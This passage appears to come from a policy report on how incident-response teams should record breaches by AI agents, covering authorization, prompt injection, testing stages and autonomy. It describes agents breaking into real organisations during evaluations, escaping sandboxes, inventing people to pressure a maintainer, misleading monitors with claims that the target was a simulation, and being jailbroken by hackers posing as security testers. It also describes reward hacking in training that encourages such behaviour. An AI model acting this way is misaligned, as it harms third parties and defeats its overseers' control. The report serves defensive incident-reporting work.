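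The AEPD's deputy director, Francisco Pérez Bes, wrote that a third party "habría utilizado" ("reportedly used") the agent as an instrument. His account points to criminal use, though the Spanish verb form marks the claim as unconfirmed. But Markovic (2026), in *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent*, described the breach as "blamed on an AI agent acting on its own", which sounds more like an uninstructed action. The AEPD did write that the agent searched for flaws autonomously once it was inside, but an agent can do that while working for a criminal.

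All the AEPD's information came from the organisation that suffered the breach, and Pérez Bes warned that this information needed further analysis. Like Hugging Face on 16 July, that organisation could probably see what the agent did but not who had told it to. Until somebody identifies the operator or finds the agent's instructions, a Spanish clerk should enter "undetermined" for both the operator and the adversary, and add that the AEPD suspects a third party.

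Spain's existing statistics would not show this uncertainty. AEPD's *informe brechas febrero 2026* (2026), the authority's monthly report for February, counts 183 notifications of breaches with an external origin and 164 of malicious breaches. A test that escaped a developer's control would count as external, and an organisation that saw only the damage would probably call it malicious too, so the figures would not distinguish it from a criminal's attack.

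### Instructions planted by outsiders

An outsider can take over an agent without access to the computer it runs on. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. For example, a company's agent might open an invoice containing a hidden instruction to send the customer list to a stranger.

*Key Practices*, from NIST, NSA and CISA, counts a hijacked agent's actions as instructed, because an adversarial source directed them. It does the same for a model with a backdoor, meaning one that somebody has deliberately altered to misbehave on a certain cue. Such actions are "not treated as the primary cause" of a control incident. Companies that follow this rule will leave most hijackings out of their control incident totals.

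The agencies give no reason for the rule. Hoefer offers one: in a prompt injection somebody is trying to make the system misbehave, while in an uninstructed action nobody told it to act. The two also need different repairs. After a prompt injection, the operator has to find the planted text, block similar text and perhaps help the police look for its author. After an uninstructed action, the operator has to examine the task, the model's training and the limits around the agent.

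Counting hijackings separately from control incidents also makes the totals easier to interpret. The number of hijackings depends heavily on how many people attempt them, so it could double in a year even if the agents had not changed. A CERT that counted hijackings as control incidents might wrongly conclude from such a rise that agents were becoming less obedient.

The rule wrongly puts a hijacked agent in the same class as one that follows its operator's orders. A gang's agent that steals data on the gang's orders is "instructed", and so is a hospital's agent that leaks records because of a line in an email. The gang's agent did what its operator wanted, while the hospital's agent broke its operator's limits because it treated a stranger's text as a command. The hospital would reasonably regard this as losing control of the agent. The hospital is also a victim, and it can switch the agent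 off and hand over the logs.

This objection is right about what a CERT needs to know, but it doesn't require a different definition of a control incident. The form can have separate fields for whether the operator permitted the action and whether an adversary directed it. The gang's agent would then get "yes" for both, while the hospital's would get "no" for the first and "yes" for the second, so the CERT could count hijackings separately from control incidents. A single "instructed or uninstructed" field would not distinguish the two cases.

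Some events will include both directed and uninstructed actions. Suppose the planted line asks for the customer list, and the agent steals a colleague's password to get it. The adversary never mentioned a password but wanted the list and set no limits on how to get it, so the theft should count as directed. If the agent then used the password for something unrelated to the request, that would be uninstructed. The clerk can record both because the fields apply to particular actions.

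An operator also has a reason to blame a hijacker, because a hijacking is less embarrassing than an agent that misbehaved unprompted and wouldn't count toward the company's total of control incidents. A CERT should therefore ask for the planted text or a log showing that the agent read it before acting. If the operator provides neither, the CERT should record the involvement of an adversary as "undetermined".

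### Broad goals and unstated limits

AISI's test shows how a broad goal can lead a model to take a forbidden step. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as it normally did at the time, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions that affected real people and organisations.

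Internet access did not amount to permission from AISI, the operator, for whatever the model did online, just as an employer who gives a cleaner the keys to an office has not permitted the cleaner to read the files. The task concerned a simulated network, and the model took no such actions in the other 34 runs, so the instructions did not force it to. The operator field should be marked "no", with a note that internet access was on, because access made the forbidden step easier to foresee.

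Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes such incidents partly to its models' "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". This also supports "no", since it faults the model's conduct as well as the test's design.

The best evidence in such cases is the written task, including any list of permitted targets, and a record of what the operator approved during the run. It would be fairer to classify the action as authorized if the operator had told the agent to use any means, or had watched it take the same step before and let it continue. Approval should cover only what the operator knew about. When OpenAI's on-call staff let a run continue on 27 June, they permitted at most what the alert showed, which did not include a break-in at Hugging Face two weeks later.

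Anthropic's four earlier incidents look similar from outside but need a different answer. Claude was instructed that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake connected it to the open internet, and it broke into real systems. The operator had directed the hacking but was wrong about the targets. The systems' owners had not consented, and there was no adversary. This is an operator's error, the second row of the table of combinations, so the clerk should enter "yes" for the operator with the note "in error".

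That answer could change partway through a run. If the log shows that a model realised its target was real and continued anyway, the operator's permission no longer covered its actions, and the answer for every later action should be "no". Anthropic names "motivated reasoning" as another of the problems behind its incidents, which suggests that at least one model had reason to doubt it was in a simulation and dismissed that doubt. An agent's written reasoning is the best evidence of what it believed, though it may omit something that influenced the agent. If the reasoning does not show what the model believed, the answer from that point should be "undetermined".

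Sometimes the operator never stated the limit. NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to give agents a clear task scope, with any restrictions and rules of engagement, but nobody can list every limit in advance. A CERT therefore needs evidence of implicit limits that the operator could not have invented afterwards.

A technical control is good evidence of a limit even if nobody wrote the limit down as a rule. Anthropic's October report includes cases in which Claude got around restrictions in its tool for fetching web pages. Whoever restricted the tool had shown what the agent was not supposed to do. The owner of a public page might not have minded the visit, so authorization in such a case could be recorded as "no" for the operator and "yes" for the owner.

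A fault differs from a control because it does not forbid anything. When the practice visa form failed to load, the limit on what was permitted came from the task.

If the operator had said nothing relevant and the agent broke into somebody else's system, the clerk should enter "no" in the operator field. Silence is harder to interpret when the agent stayed on the operator's own machines, where engineers often let agents install software or delete files without asking. In that case, the clerk should check whether the operator had knowingly allowed the same action in earlier runs, and enter "undetermined" if no record shows whether it had.

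### Valid credentials and delegated tasks

A working password does not prove that the system's owner authorized the agent's access. In July, an agent found valid Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, but nobody had issued them to OpenAI. The login in the Spanish case doesn't establish permission either, because the records would look the same whether the agent had stolen the password, guessed it or received it from an employee.

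An agent that legitimately holds a login but uses it for something else is harder to classify. Suppose a hospital gives a supplier's agent an account for checking stock levels, and the agent uses it to read patient records. The hospital did not permit this use, so the owner field for that action should be "no". Whether the supplier authorized it depends on the task it gave the agent. To settle both questions, a CERT needs the contract or access policy under which the hospital issued the account, and the agent's log of where it got the password and what it was trying to do.

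Weak security is not permission either. Anthropic's October report includes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that its owner had put behind an access token or a fee. Even if the restriction was easy to avoid, it showed the terms on which the owner allowed access. But if several people share an account and its owner kept no record of what it was for, it may be impossible to tell whether a particular use was allowed. In that case, "undetermined" is the right classification for the owner's permission as well.

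Delegation causes a different problem, because the agent that takes the forbidden step may have been following another agent's orders. *Key Practices* says a system of several sub-agents can count as a single agent, which works if one organisation runs them all. An agent cannot pass on a permission it does not have, so the clerk should trace the messages back to the last instruction from a person or organisation and check what it allowed.

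The "GO" message that prompted one of OpenAI's agents to resume in July therefore does not change how the event is classified. The agent that posted it had no authority to permit this, so the operator field is still "no". The message was not adversarial direction either, because that agent was working for the same company on the same tests. If it were, a company could remove most of its control incidents from the total by having its agents work in pairs.

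The chain can also begin with a hijacked agent. If an adversary takes over one agent with a planted instruction, and that agent passes the instruction to ten others, the adversary has directed all eleven.

When the agents belong to different organisations, the authorization questions need separate answers for each operator. Suppose a travel company's agent asks a hotel's booking agent for the names of all its guests, and the hotel's agent sends them. If the travel company had asked its agent only for room prices, neither operator permitted what its agent did, and nobody hijacked either agent. If the travel company wanted the names and knew it should not have them, it was an adversary directing the hotel's agent. The messages between the agents might be identical in both cases, so a CERT needs the travel company's original instruction to its agent to tell them apart. Until the CERT has that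 instruction, the adversary field in the hotel's report should be "undetermined".

### When to enter "undetermined"

"Undetermined" should mean that somebody considered the question but could not settle it from the evidence. A blank could also mean that the clerk skipped the field. "No" should mean that somebody has checked relevant evidence, such as the agent's instructions. A clerk should not enter "no" for the adversary merely because nobody has demanded a ransom, or "yes" merely because the damage was severe.

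Most first reports from affected organisations will have one firm answer and two undetermined ones. Hugging Face could have said on 16 July that it had not permitted the intrusion. It could not have known what the operator had permitted, and its best guess was only that an adversary was involved. These answers are still more useful than "unauthorised", because the form shows which facts are missing, so the CERT knows to get them from the operator.

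A CERT should not change those answers on the operator's word alone, because an operator has an interest in denying that it permitted a break-in. The CERT should ask for the agent's log and for the instructions as they stood when the run began. If the operator kept neither, the answer may have to stay "undetermined" permanently, and the CERT should note that the records no longer exist so that nobody keeps waiting for them.

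Even a thorough company can miss evidence at first. Anthropic found three of its four incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what its models did. The search missed some transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Anthropic found the fourth incident, a break-in from January, in those transcripts in August while preparing material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, but found no further cases as serious. When an operator tells a CERT that it has found no sign of a hijacking, the CERT should therefore ask which records the operator searched and how.

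Published totals should show undetermined cases separately. If a CERT recorded 100 agent incidents in a year, with 60 classed as criminal use, 15 as uninstructed and 25 as undetermined, the true number of uninstructed cases could be from 15 to 40. A form designed around human attackers encourages clerks to count the 25 undetermined cases as criminal use, which would make the figure of 15 look certain.

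## Testing, internal use and deployment

After separating uninstructed actions from crimes, a CERT still needs to know why the operator was running the agent. If an agent breaks into a company's systems during a test by its developer, the developer has to fix the test, but if it does so while working for a paying customer, other customers may face the same risk. The parties to an incident will often fill in a yes-or-no box marked "test" differently, although such a box is the simplest way to record the distinction.

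In one of Anthropic's evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 got into the live database of a real security company. A clerk at Anthropic could truthfully tick "test". A clerk at the security company could not, because for that company it was an intrusion into a working system. If the CERT kept only Anthropic's answer, somebody might later file the break-in with the dummy records in the European taxonomy's "Test" class. Four separate fields would prevent this:

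| Field | Categories | Who can usually answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of the run | Training, evaluation, internal use, limited release, general deployment | Operator or developer |
| Affected system | Simulated, real | The system's owner |
| Outside access | Intended, left open by mistake, gained by getting past a control, none | Operator, or whoever set up the environment |
| Safeguards | As in general release, reduced, none | Operator or developer |

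Each field also needs an "undetermined" option. "Outside access" means a connection to anything beyond the environment the operator set up for the run. The clerk should answer the affected-system question separately for each system, because an agent can attack simulated and real systems in the same run. In another of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 spent roughly its first 1,800 actions on a simulated target before turning to a real company.

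### The stage of the run

The five stages differ in what people are using the model for:

- **Training:** the developer is still changing the model according to how well it does its tasks.
- **Evaluation:** somebody is measuring what the model can do or how it behaves.
- **Internal use:** the developer's own staff are using the model for real work, such as writing code.
- **Limited release:** selected outside organisations are using it.
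- **General deployment:** any customer can use it, or anyone can download it.

The answer should describe the run rather than the model, because a model can be on sale while its developer is also testing it, as GPT-5.6 Sol was in July while OpenAI tested it. Tests by an outside body such as AISI count as evaluations, and so does a bank's trial of a commercial agent on a copy of its accounts. The operator field will show that the bank was running the agent. The CERT can use a model's name and version to look up whether it was on sale.

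Training needs its own category because an agent may learn from what it does there. If the agent completes its task by getting around a limit, training may reward that behaviour and make it more likely. Anthropic tested this by training a model in 80 flawed environments where it could score well by cheating. In later simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems, and none of Anthropic's ordinary models misbehaved to the same degree. OpenAI has said that the Medicare breach happened during internal training and evaluation, so it is unclear whether the model was learning from the run.

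The OECD's public monitor has no field for whether an incident occurred in testing, internal use or deployment. Its entry on Anthropic's incidents, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, has categories for the industry, the type of harm and who suffered it, but the fact that these were tests appears only in the free text. The entry also lists the AI system's task as "event/anomaly detection", although the agents were breaking into systems.

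### Which safeguards were off

The form should ask how the safeguards compared with those on the developer's general-release products, because "normal" safeguards vary with the stage. For example, Anthropic's general-release models come with classifiers, which are filters that block prohibited cyber work as it happens. Mythos 5 goes to selected partners without them, so a partner could truthfully report that its normal safeguards were on.

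A clerk who records safeguards as "reduced" should list which ones were missing. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models lacked the classifiers but still had their safety training. Developers sometimes test versions without that training too, and a break-in by one of those versions would be weaker evidence about the product on sale.

This field also helps a CERT decide whether to warn a developer's customers. Anthropic checked three of its incidents against the classifiers on a commercial model, Claude Fable 5, and found that the classifiers would have blocked all three. Anthropic was assessing its own product after the event, but the finding is a reason to treat the incidents as less urgent for ordinary users.

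### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Staff stopped all cyber evaluations the same day and had identified three incidents by the next day. On 27 July they notified the affected organisations, though they could not immediately reach one of them, and the other two had not noticed anything.

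That search missed the fourth incident because it relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, a shortcut Anthropic took to disclose quickly. The much larger scan that followed also covered training runs and evaluations unrelated to hacking.

All four incidents happened in the same kind of exercise, in which Claude had to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's partner Irregular had built the test environment, and SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* confirms this for the fourth case. Neither company knew that a configuration mistake had left the internet connection open, and the instructions set no limits on where Claude could look. In every run, one model worked alone for 10 to 34 hours.

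| Model | Date | Runs | Effect on real organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | 1 | Gained administrator access to a third party's system, collected credentials, changed settings and read one person's personal information |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Between April and July 2026 | 4 | Took credentials from a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, reached several hundred rows of its data and deleted a user account |
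| Claude Mythos 5 | Between April and July 2026 | 1 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Apparently June 2026 | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, downloaded files and left a remote-control script |

Anthropic has not given an exact date for each incident. The June date is inferred from a date in the research model's reasoning. A CERT would need the exact times, because an affected organisation cannot search its logs for an intrusion dated only "between April and July".

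The number of affected organisations is also uncertain in the Mythos 5 case. Anthropic counts one, the security company whose database the model entered. But the model had also published its software on PyPI, a public registry of Python code. PyPI removed it within an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors that install new packages to inspect them. If so, most of them probably suffered little, but a CERT should still list them and PyPI under the same case number, because each may hold part of the evidence.

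In at least three of the incidents, the trouble started when the model got stuck. Opus 4.7 could not find the hidden data, and the research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented this, and it tried seven more times during the run. OpenAI's agents had also been stuck in July. A field for this would be hard to define, but the operator should state in the written description whether the agent could have completed its task as intended and whether it could stop.

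### The AI Security Institute's incident

AISI's incident looks much like Anthropic's from the outside. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, although it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

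AISI's security monitoring detected unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. Out-Law, a news service run by the law firm Pinsent Masons, reports that AISI briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre later that day.

The table codes both cases, with OpenAI's July intrusion for comparison.

| Field | Anthropic's four incidents | AISI's incident | Hugging Face intrusion |
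|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of the run | Evaluation | Evaluation | Evaluation |
| Affected systems | Real | Real | Real |
| Outside access | Left open by mistake | Intended | Gained by getting past a control |
| Safeguards | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |

Only the outside-access field separates Anthropic's incidents from OpenAI's. The field needs more options than "yes" and "no", because a simple "not intended" would group the two together. Anthropic has pointed out that its models used an open path, whereas OpenAI's exploited an unknown flaw to escape. The distinction is sound, although Anthropic has an obvious interest in it.

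A CERT can also use the answer to identify what the operator has to fix. Anthropic now requires its partners to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed. That check would not have helped AISI, which had opened the connection itself so that agents could download tools. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit the decision soon enough as models improved. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation and is building finer controls on what agents can reach. In OpenAI's case, the sandbox needed to be stronger.

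"Intended" describes only the connection. The authorization fields record whether the operator permitted what the agent did online. AISI had given its agents no explicit instructions about their online actions.

### When an agent takes a real system for a simulation

In its July report, Anthropic explained the incidents largely by saying that Claude believed the real systems were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew much of that explanation and said that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs from the model's own statements. This is a reason against adding a box for such beliefs to the reporting form.

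During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly identified evidence of a real system in its written reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic then showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. The model could recognise the signs, but during the task it mostly explained them away or ignored them.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) added information to the model's notes showing that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, then resumed AISI's most serious run in a simulation. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 kept attacking in every sample, even though it usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. When the notes also told it not to attack, it still continued in three of 25 samples.

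Logs can therefore show what an agent stated, what evidence it had seen by then and what it did next, but they cannot establish what it believed. Anthropic also examined the model's internal workings and found weak signs of unspoken doubt, but it considers those results inconclusive. No CERT could repeat that analysis.

A box for agents that mistook a real system for a simulation would also be wrong for two of Anthropic's four incidents. In one, Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run, the model acted against the company's system 69% of the time, and 67% of the time when given extra evidence that the company was real. A notice forbidding access reduced this to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. For that model, permission mattered far more than whether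 the target was real. In the other incident, a version of Opus 4.6 also never described its surroundings as simulated, and mostly treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise.

A better field would record the agent's stated view of the target, with four categories: simulated, real and part of the task, real and outside the task, or not stated. The operator would fill it in from the log and note the time of any change. The research model would have two entries, because it first decided it was inside a copy of the internet and later recognised a real company and stopped. The field would mainly help the developer decide whether to correct the instructions, the training or both. The operator would not need to complete it until the follow-up report.

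Analysts should review the actions in an agent's log before its explanations, because the explanations could mislead a tired analyst. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it had access to the model's reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. The model's claims about a simulation had misled the monitor into finding nothing wrong.

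Schemes should disregard the agent's view of the target when they fill in the affected-system field and rate severity. The security company's credentials were stolen and had to be replaced, regardless of what Mythos 5 had written about simulations. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly recommend that people who test models count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's output describes its environment as simulated.

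### Whether to exempt tests

The main argument for exempting tests from reporting is that developers and evaluators might otherwise run fewer of them, or easier ones. AISI switched off safeguards and allowed internet access to learn what a capable attacker could do with the models. If every such test could lead to an official incident report, an evaluator might block internet access and accept a less realistic result. A small laboratory would have more reason to do this than a government institute.

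Events after July give this argument only limited support. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and some of its riskier training, but it did so to fix its safeguards, and the evaluations had resumed by the end of August under stricter rules. AISI also disclosed its incident publicly, and it plans to keep testing. But both are well-funded organisations that disclosed voluntarily, so their conduct does not show how a small evaluator would respond to a legal duty backed by a fine.

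Another objection is that tests reveal little about ordinary use. AISI stresses that nobody can buy the models in the configurations it tested, and Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Both are reasonable points and good reasons to publish separate totals for testing, internal use and deployment, which a CERT can do only if it has recorded the tests.

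One argument for including tests is that affected organisations might otherwise never learn of an incident. The first two that Anthropic contacted did not know that anyone had been in their systems, and an operator exempt from reporting tests would have had no duty to tell them or a CERT. The notification steps in *Key Practices*, from NIST, NSA and CISA, are voluntary. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes that the document focuses particularly on unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards, but Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that it leaves victims dangerously exposed.

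Tests can also reveal a failure before a model is released to the public. AISI says it exists to uncover this kind of behaviour. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats the July intrusion as a warning of worse failures from more capable models. Anthropic's experience supports this view, because the accidents revealed more serious misbehaviour than its planned pre-release checks had. Anthropic has since added similar scenarios to those checks.

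Simulated tests may not replace that evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios like AISI's incident. Newer Anthropic models attacked outsiders far less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that they were being tested. The researchers could not tell whether the models had improved or had just recognised the test. Records of what agents did to real systems avoid part of this problem, although those agents knew they were in a hacking exercise.

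However, schemes should not require a report of everything that goes wrong in a test. In the same scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, but every outsider was simulated and the tests were meant to find such behaviour. Reporting each of those runs individually would overwhelm a CERT and penalise the researchers looking for the problem, so they should at most be included in periodic totals.

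The affected-system field offers a workable way to decide which tests are exempt from reporting. A test should be exempt if every system the agent reached was simulated or belonged to someone who had agreed to take part. If the agent reaches a real system without the owner's permission, the operator should report the event as it would at any other stage. Protecting those who report promptly and honestly would do more to keep people testing than a wider exemption would, and the affected organisations would still be informed.

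A wider exemption would also give operators a reason to call almost any internal work a test. The agent in the Medicare breach was researching medical spending, which could be described as an evaluation, a training task or ordinary office work. Under a wider exemption, whether OpenAI had to tell Australia about the breach would have depended on which label it chose.

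## Autonomy level

A CERT can't tell from the word "autonomous" whether people were approving every stage of an attack or not watching at all, and its next steps depend on which it was. Somebody who was checking the agent's work can explain why it was allowed to continue, and may be responsible for that decision. If nobody was checking, the operator needs better monitoring, and the same thing may be happening in its other runs.

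In an incident record, autonomy should mean how far the agent acted without human involvement. Clerks could easily confuse this with how capable the agent was, whether it had permission, or how fast it worked.

### Capability, permission and speed

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a simple agent that runs calculations in the background all day has a lot.

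METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. That figure measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model worked alone. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in ordinary use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, only about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 42 minutes. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

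Autonomy is also separate from permission, and a clerk who took "autonomous" to mean "unauthorised" would misclassify both of the following cases. In the case Google reported in November 2026, the hackers left their system to attack by itself, so it had high autonomy and its operators' full permission. If an engineer approved each command an agent used to get into another company's server, the agent would have little autonomy, but it would still lack the server owner's permission.

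Speed alone does not establish autonomy, though it is the most tempting of the three to rely on because it appears in the affected organisation's own logs. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) goes too far in treating the pace of the attackers' requests as proof that the AI was working autonomously. No person can type several requests a second, but an ordinary scanning program can send far more than that after somebody presses one key. A fast log therefore shows that a machine carried out the steps, but not whether a machine chose them. An agent that sent one email a day for a month, with nobody checking, would be slow but highly autonomous.

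### Designed and effective autonomy

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts from universities and industry to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain. It separates the autonomy that an agent's design allows ("theoretical") from the autonomy the agent exercised during the incident ("effective"). On a form, "designed" is clearer than "theoretical" because the clerk can see from it that the answer is in the agent's design.

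Their example is an agent whose code exposes private data. At the low end of autonomy, a person approved the code and chose to deploy it. At the high end, the user had let the agent run continuously, and it executed the code unsupervised. They add that autonomy can vary between tools, types of action and moments in the same run, so a single autonomy level may not describe a long incident.

An incident form needs to record both the designed and the actual level of autonomy because the difference helps show what to fix. In July, OpenAI's agents acted far more independently than they were designed to, so the limits around them had failed. If an agent does damage while staying within its designed autonomy, the limits worked and the operator should reconsider the design. Actual autonomy can also be lower than designed, as when an engineer happens to be watching a run that didn't require supervision.

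The entry for designed autonomy should describe the settings in force during the run, which often differ from the defaults in the product's manual. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but Anthropic found that new users let it run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

Pustozerova and colleagues leave open how to document autonomy. The obvious candidate is one of the published scales.

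### Two scales compared

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale for controlling undersea machines remotely, and to the levels of driving automation that regulators and carmakers now share. For AI agents, it adopts the five-level scale of Feng and colleagues, which defines each level by the role left to the user. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has a six-level scale modelled on the one for cars. Its chief executive proposed the scale in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026), which defines the levels mainly by what a human has to approve.

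| Level | Feng and colleagues: the user's role | Reavis: what humans approve or control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (no such level) | Humans perform every action; the AI only informs them |
| 1 | Operator: plans and directs the work, with the agent helping on request | Every action |
| 2 | Collaborator: shares planning and work, and can take over at any time | A plan or batch of actions, which the AI then carries out |
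| 3 | Consultant: gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | The boundaries; the AI acts within them and asks about anything beyond |
| 4 | Approver: steps in only for obstacles or consequential actions | Nothing in advance; humans watch for anomalies and intervene |
| 5 | Observer: can only watch, or shut the agent off | Only broad strategy; the AI can set its own goals |

The same event can get quite different levels on the two scales, even though the levels look parallel. For each case below, this report uses the level on each scale whose definition fits most closely. Neither Feng and colleagues nor Reavis rated these cases.

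| Event | Feng and colleagues | Reavis |
|---|---|---|
| An agent plans a job and asks a person to approve each command | 1 or 4 | 1 |
| Hackers approve each stage of an attack and an agent carries it out | 4 | 2 |
| An agent may spend up to $1,000 and must ask before spending more | 4 | 3 |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 5 | 4 or 5 |

The top row is the most troubling for a CERT, because two careful analysts using the same scale could choose levels three apart. The agent cannot act without its user, which suggests level 1, but the user only approves its actions, which suggests level 4. In the bottom row, the level depends on what counts as a goal. People had told OpenAI's agents to solve the test, and the agents chose to look for the answers at Hugging Face. An analyst who sees that choice as setting a goal would pick Reavis's level 5, and one who sees it as a means would pick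 level 4.

The labels can also be ambiguous. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces another scale, in which level 2 is "AI as a consultant", meaning that the AI contributes only when a human calls on it. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the user, and the agent is in charge. An incident record that contains only the word "consultant" could therefore refer to either arrangement.

Both scales suit their intended purpose of deciding how much freedom to give an agent and what controls to put around it. Feng and colleagues want independent bodies to certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, and a CERT could use that certificate to establish the agent's designed autonomy. But the certificate would lapse if the agent's tools or surroundings changed, as the surroundings did in July when the agents reached the internet. Reavis asks how anyone would verify that a system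 is operating at its claimed level, but offers no answer yet.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) proposes rating an agent by reading its code, which would cost little and require no test runs. This could help classify designed autonomy, but code cannot show whether anyone was monitoring the agent during an incident. The method also combines human oversight with the possible impact of the agent's actions. An incident form should keep these separate, since it already records the damage elsewhere.

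### What to record instead of a level

A CERT can avoid most of these difficulties by asking for facts that a log or a witness can supply.

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Human decisions | How many times a person saw what the agent was doing and could have refused the next step |
| Actions between decisions | The largest number of logged actions between two such decisions |
| Time without review | The longest period in which nobody looked at the agent's work |
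| Chance to stop it | Who could have stopped the agent, and whether they knew that it needed stopping |

The operator should complete each field twice, once for what it planned and once for what happened. For example, an operator that planned hourly reviews but held none for two days would record both facts, which describes the designed and effective autonomy without requiring the operator to choose a level. The count should run from the agent's first hostile or forbidden action to its last. Earlier decisions, such as OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let a run continue, should go in the written description.

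None of these fields is sufficient alone. Anthropic calls duration an imperfect proxy for autonomy, since a better model can finish the same work sooner, as can several agents working in parallel. In both cases, autonomy would appear to fall even if people supervised no more than before. The number of actions partly corrects for this, but it depends on how finely the software logs them.

The operator is the best source for all four. A developer that only supplies the model sees much less. Anthropic cannot reliably tell which requests from a business customer belong to the same piece of work, and an agent that seems to run unsupervised may have a person reviewing its output later without Anthropic seeing it. Anthropic's estimate that 73% of such agents' actions involved a human in some way comes from Claude's reading of the requests. A CERT should therefore mark a developer's answers as partial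 when somebody else was the operator.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code to break into organisations, and attributed the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful. The hackers got Claude to help by posing as staff of a security company doing defensive tests. Their software divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude.

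Anthropic reported that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. In its shorter announcement, it also reported that humans stepped in at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". These people decided when to move from surveying a target to attacking it, whether to use stolen credentials to go further, and which data to take.

The percentage is the weaker figure because its base is unclear. In the full report it applies to "tactical work", but in the announcement it applies to the whole campaign, which would also include choosing targets and building the software. In one of Anthropic's worked examples, people spent 2 to 10 minutes on a sequence that took Claude 1 to 4 hours. In another, they spent 5 to 20 minutes and Claude spent 2 to 6 hours. The human share of the combined time was therefore roughly 1% to 14%, whereas Anthropic estimates human effort at 10 to 20%. Both figures can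 be right because time and effort are different measures, but a form with a field for "share of work done by AI" would collect answers that can't be compared.

The number of decisions is easier to interpret, though it also needs a defined unit. If a "hacking campaign" means the attack on one target, attacking 30 targets could have required up to 180 decisions. The true number would be lower because most attacks failed and some probably never reached the later stages.

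The table sets the campaign beside the July intrusion.

| Field | Espionage campaign | July intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Human decisions | Perhaps 4 to 6 per campaign | None reported during the break-in |
| Actions between decisions | Not published | About 17,600 recovered actions, with no known decision among them |
| Time without review | Up to about 6 hours in Anthropic's examples | About four and a half days |
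| Chance to stop it | The hackers, who reviewed each stage; Anthropic, once it had noticed | OpenAI, whose staff did not know about the break-in |

Journalists and companies have called both events autonomous, yet the events differ in every field that has an answer. The last field should name everyone who could stop the agent, because several parties may be able to. Anthropic could close the hackers' accounts and did so as it found them, over ten days of investigation, while the organisations under attack could only defend themselves.

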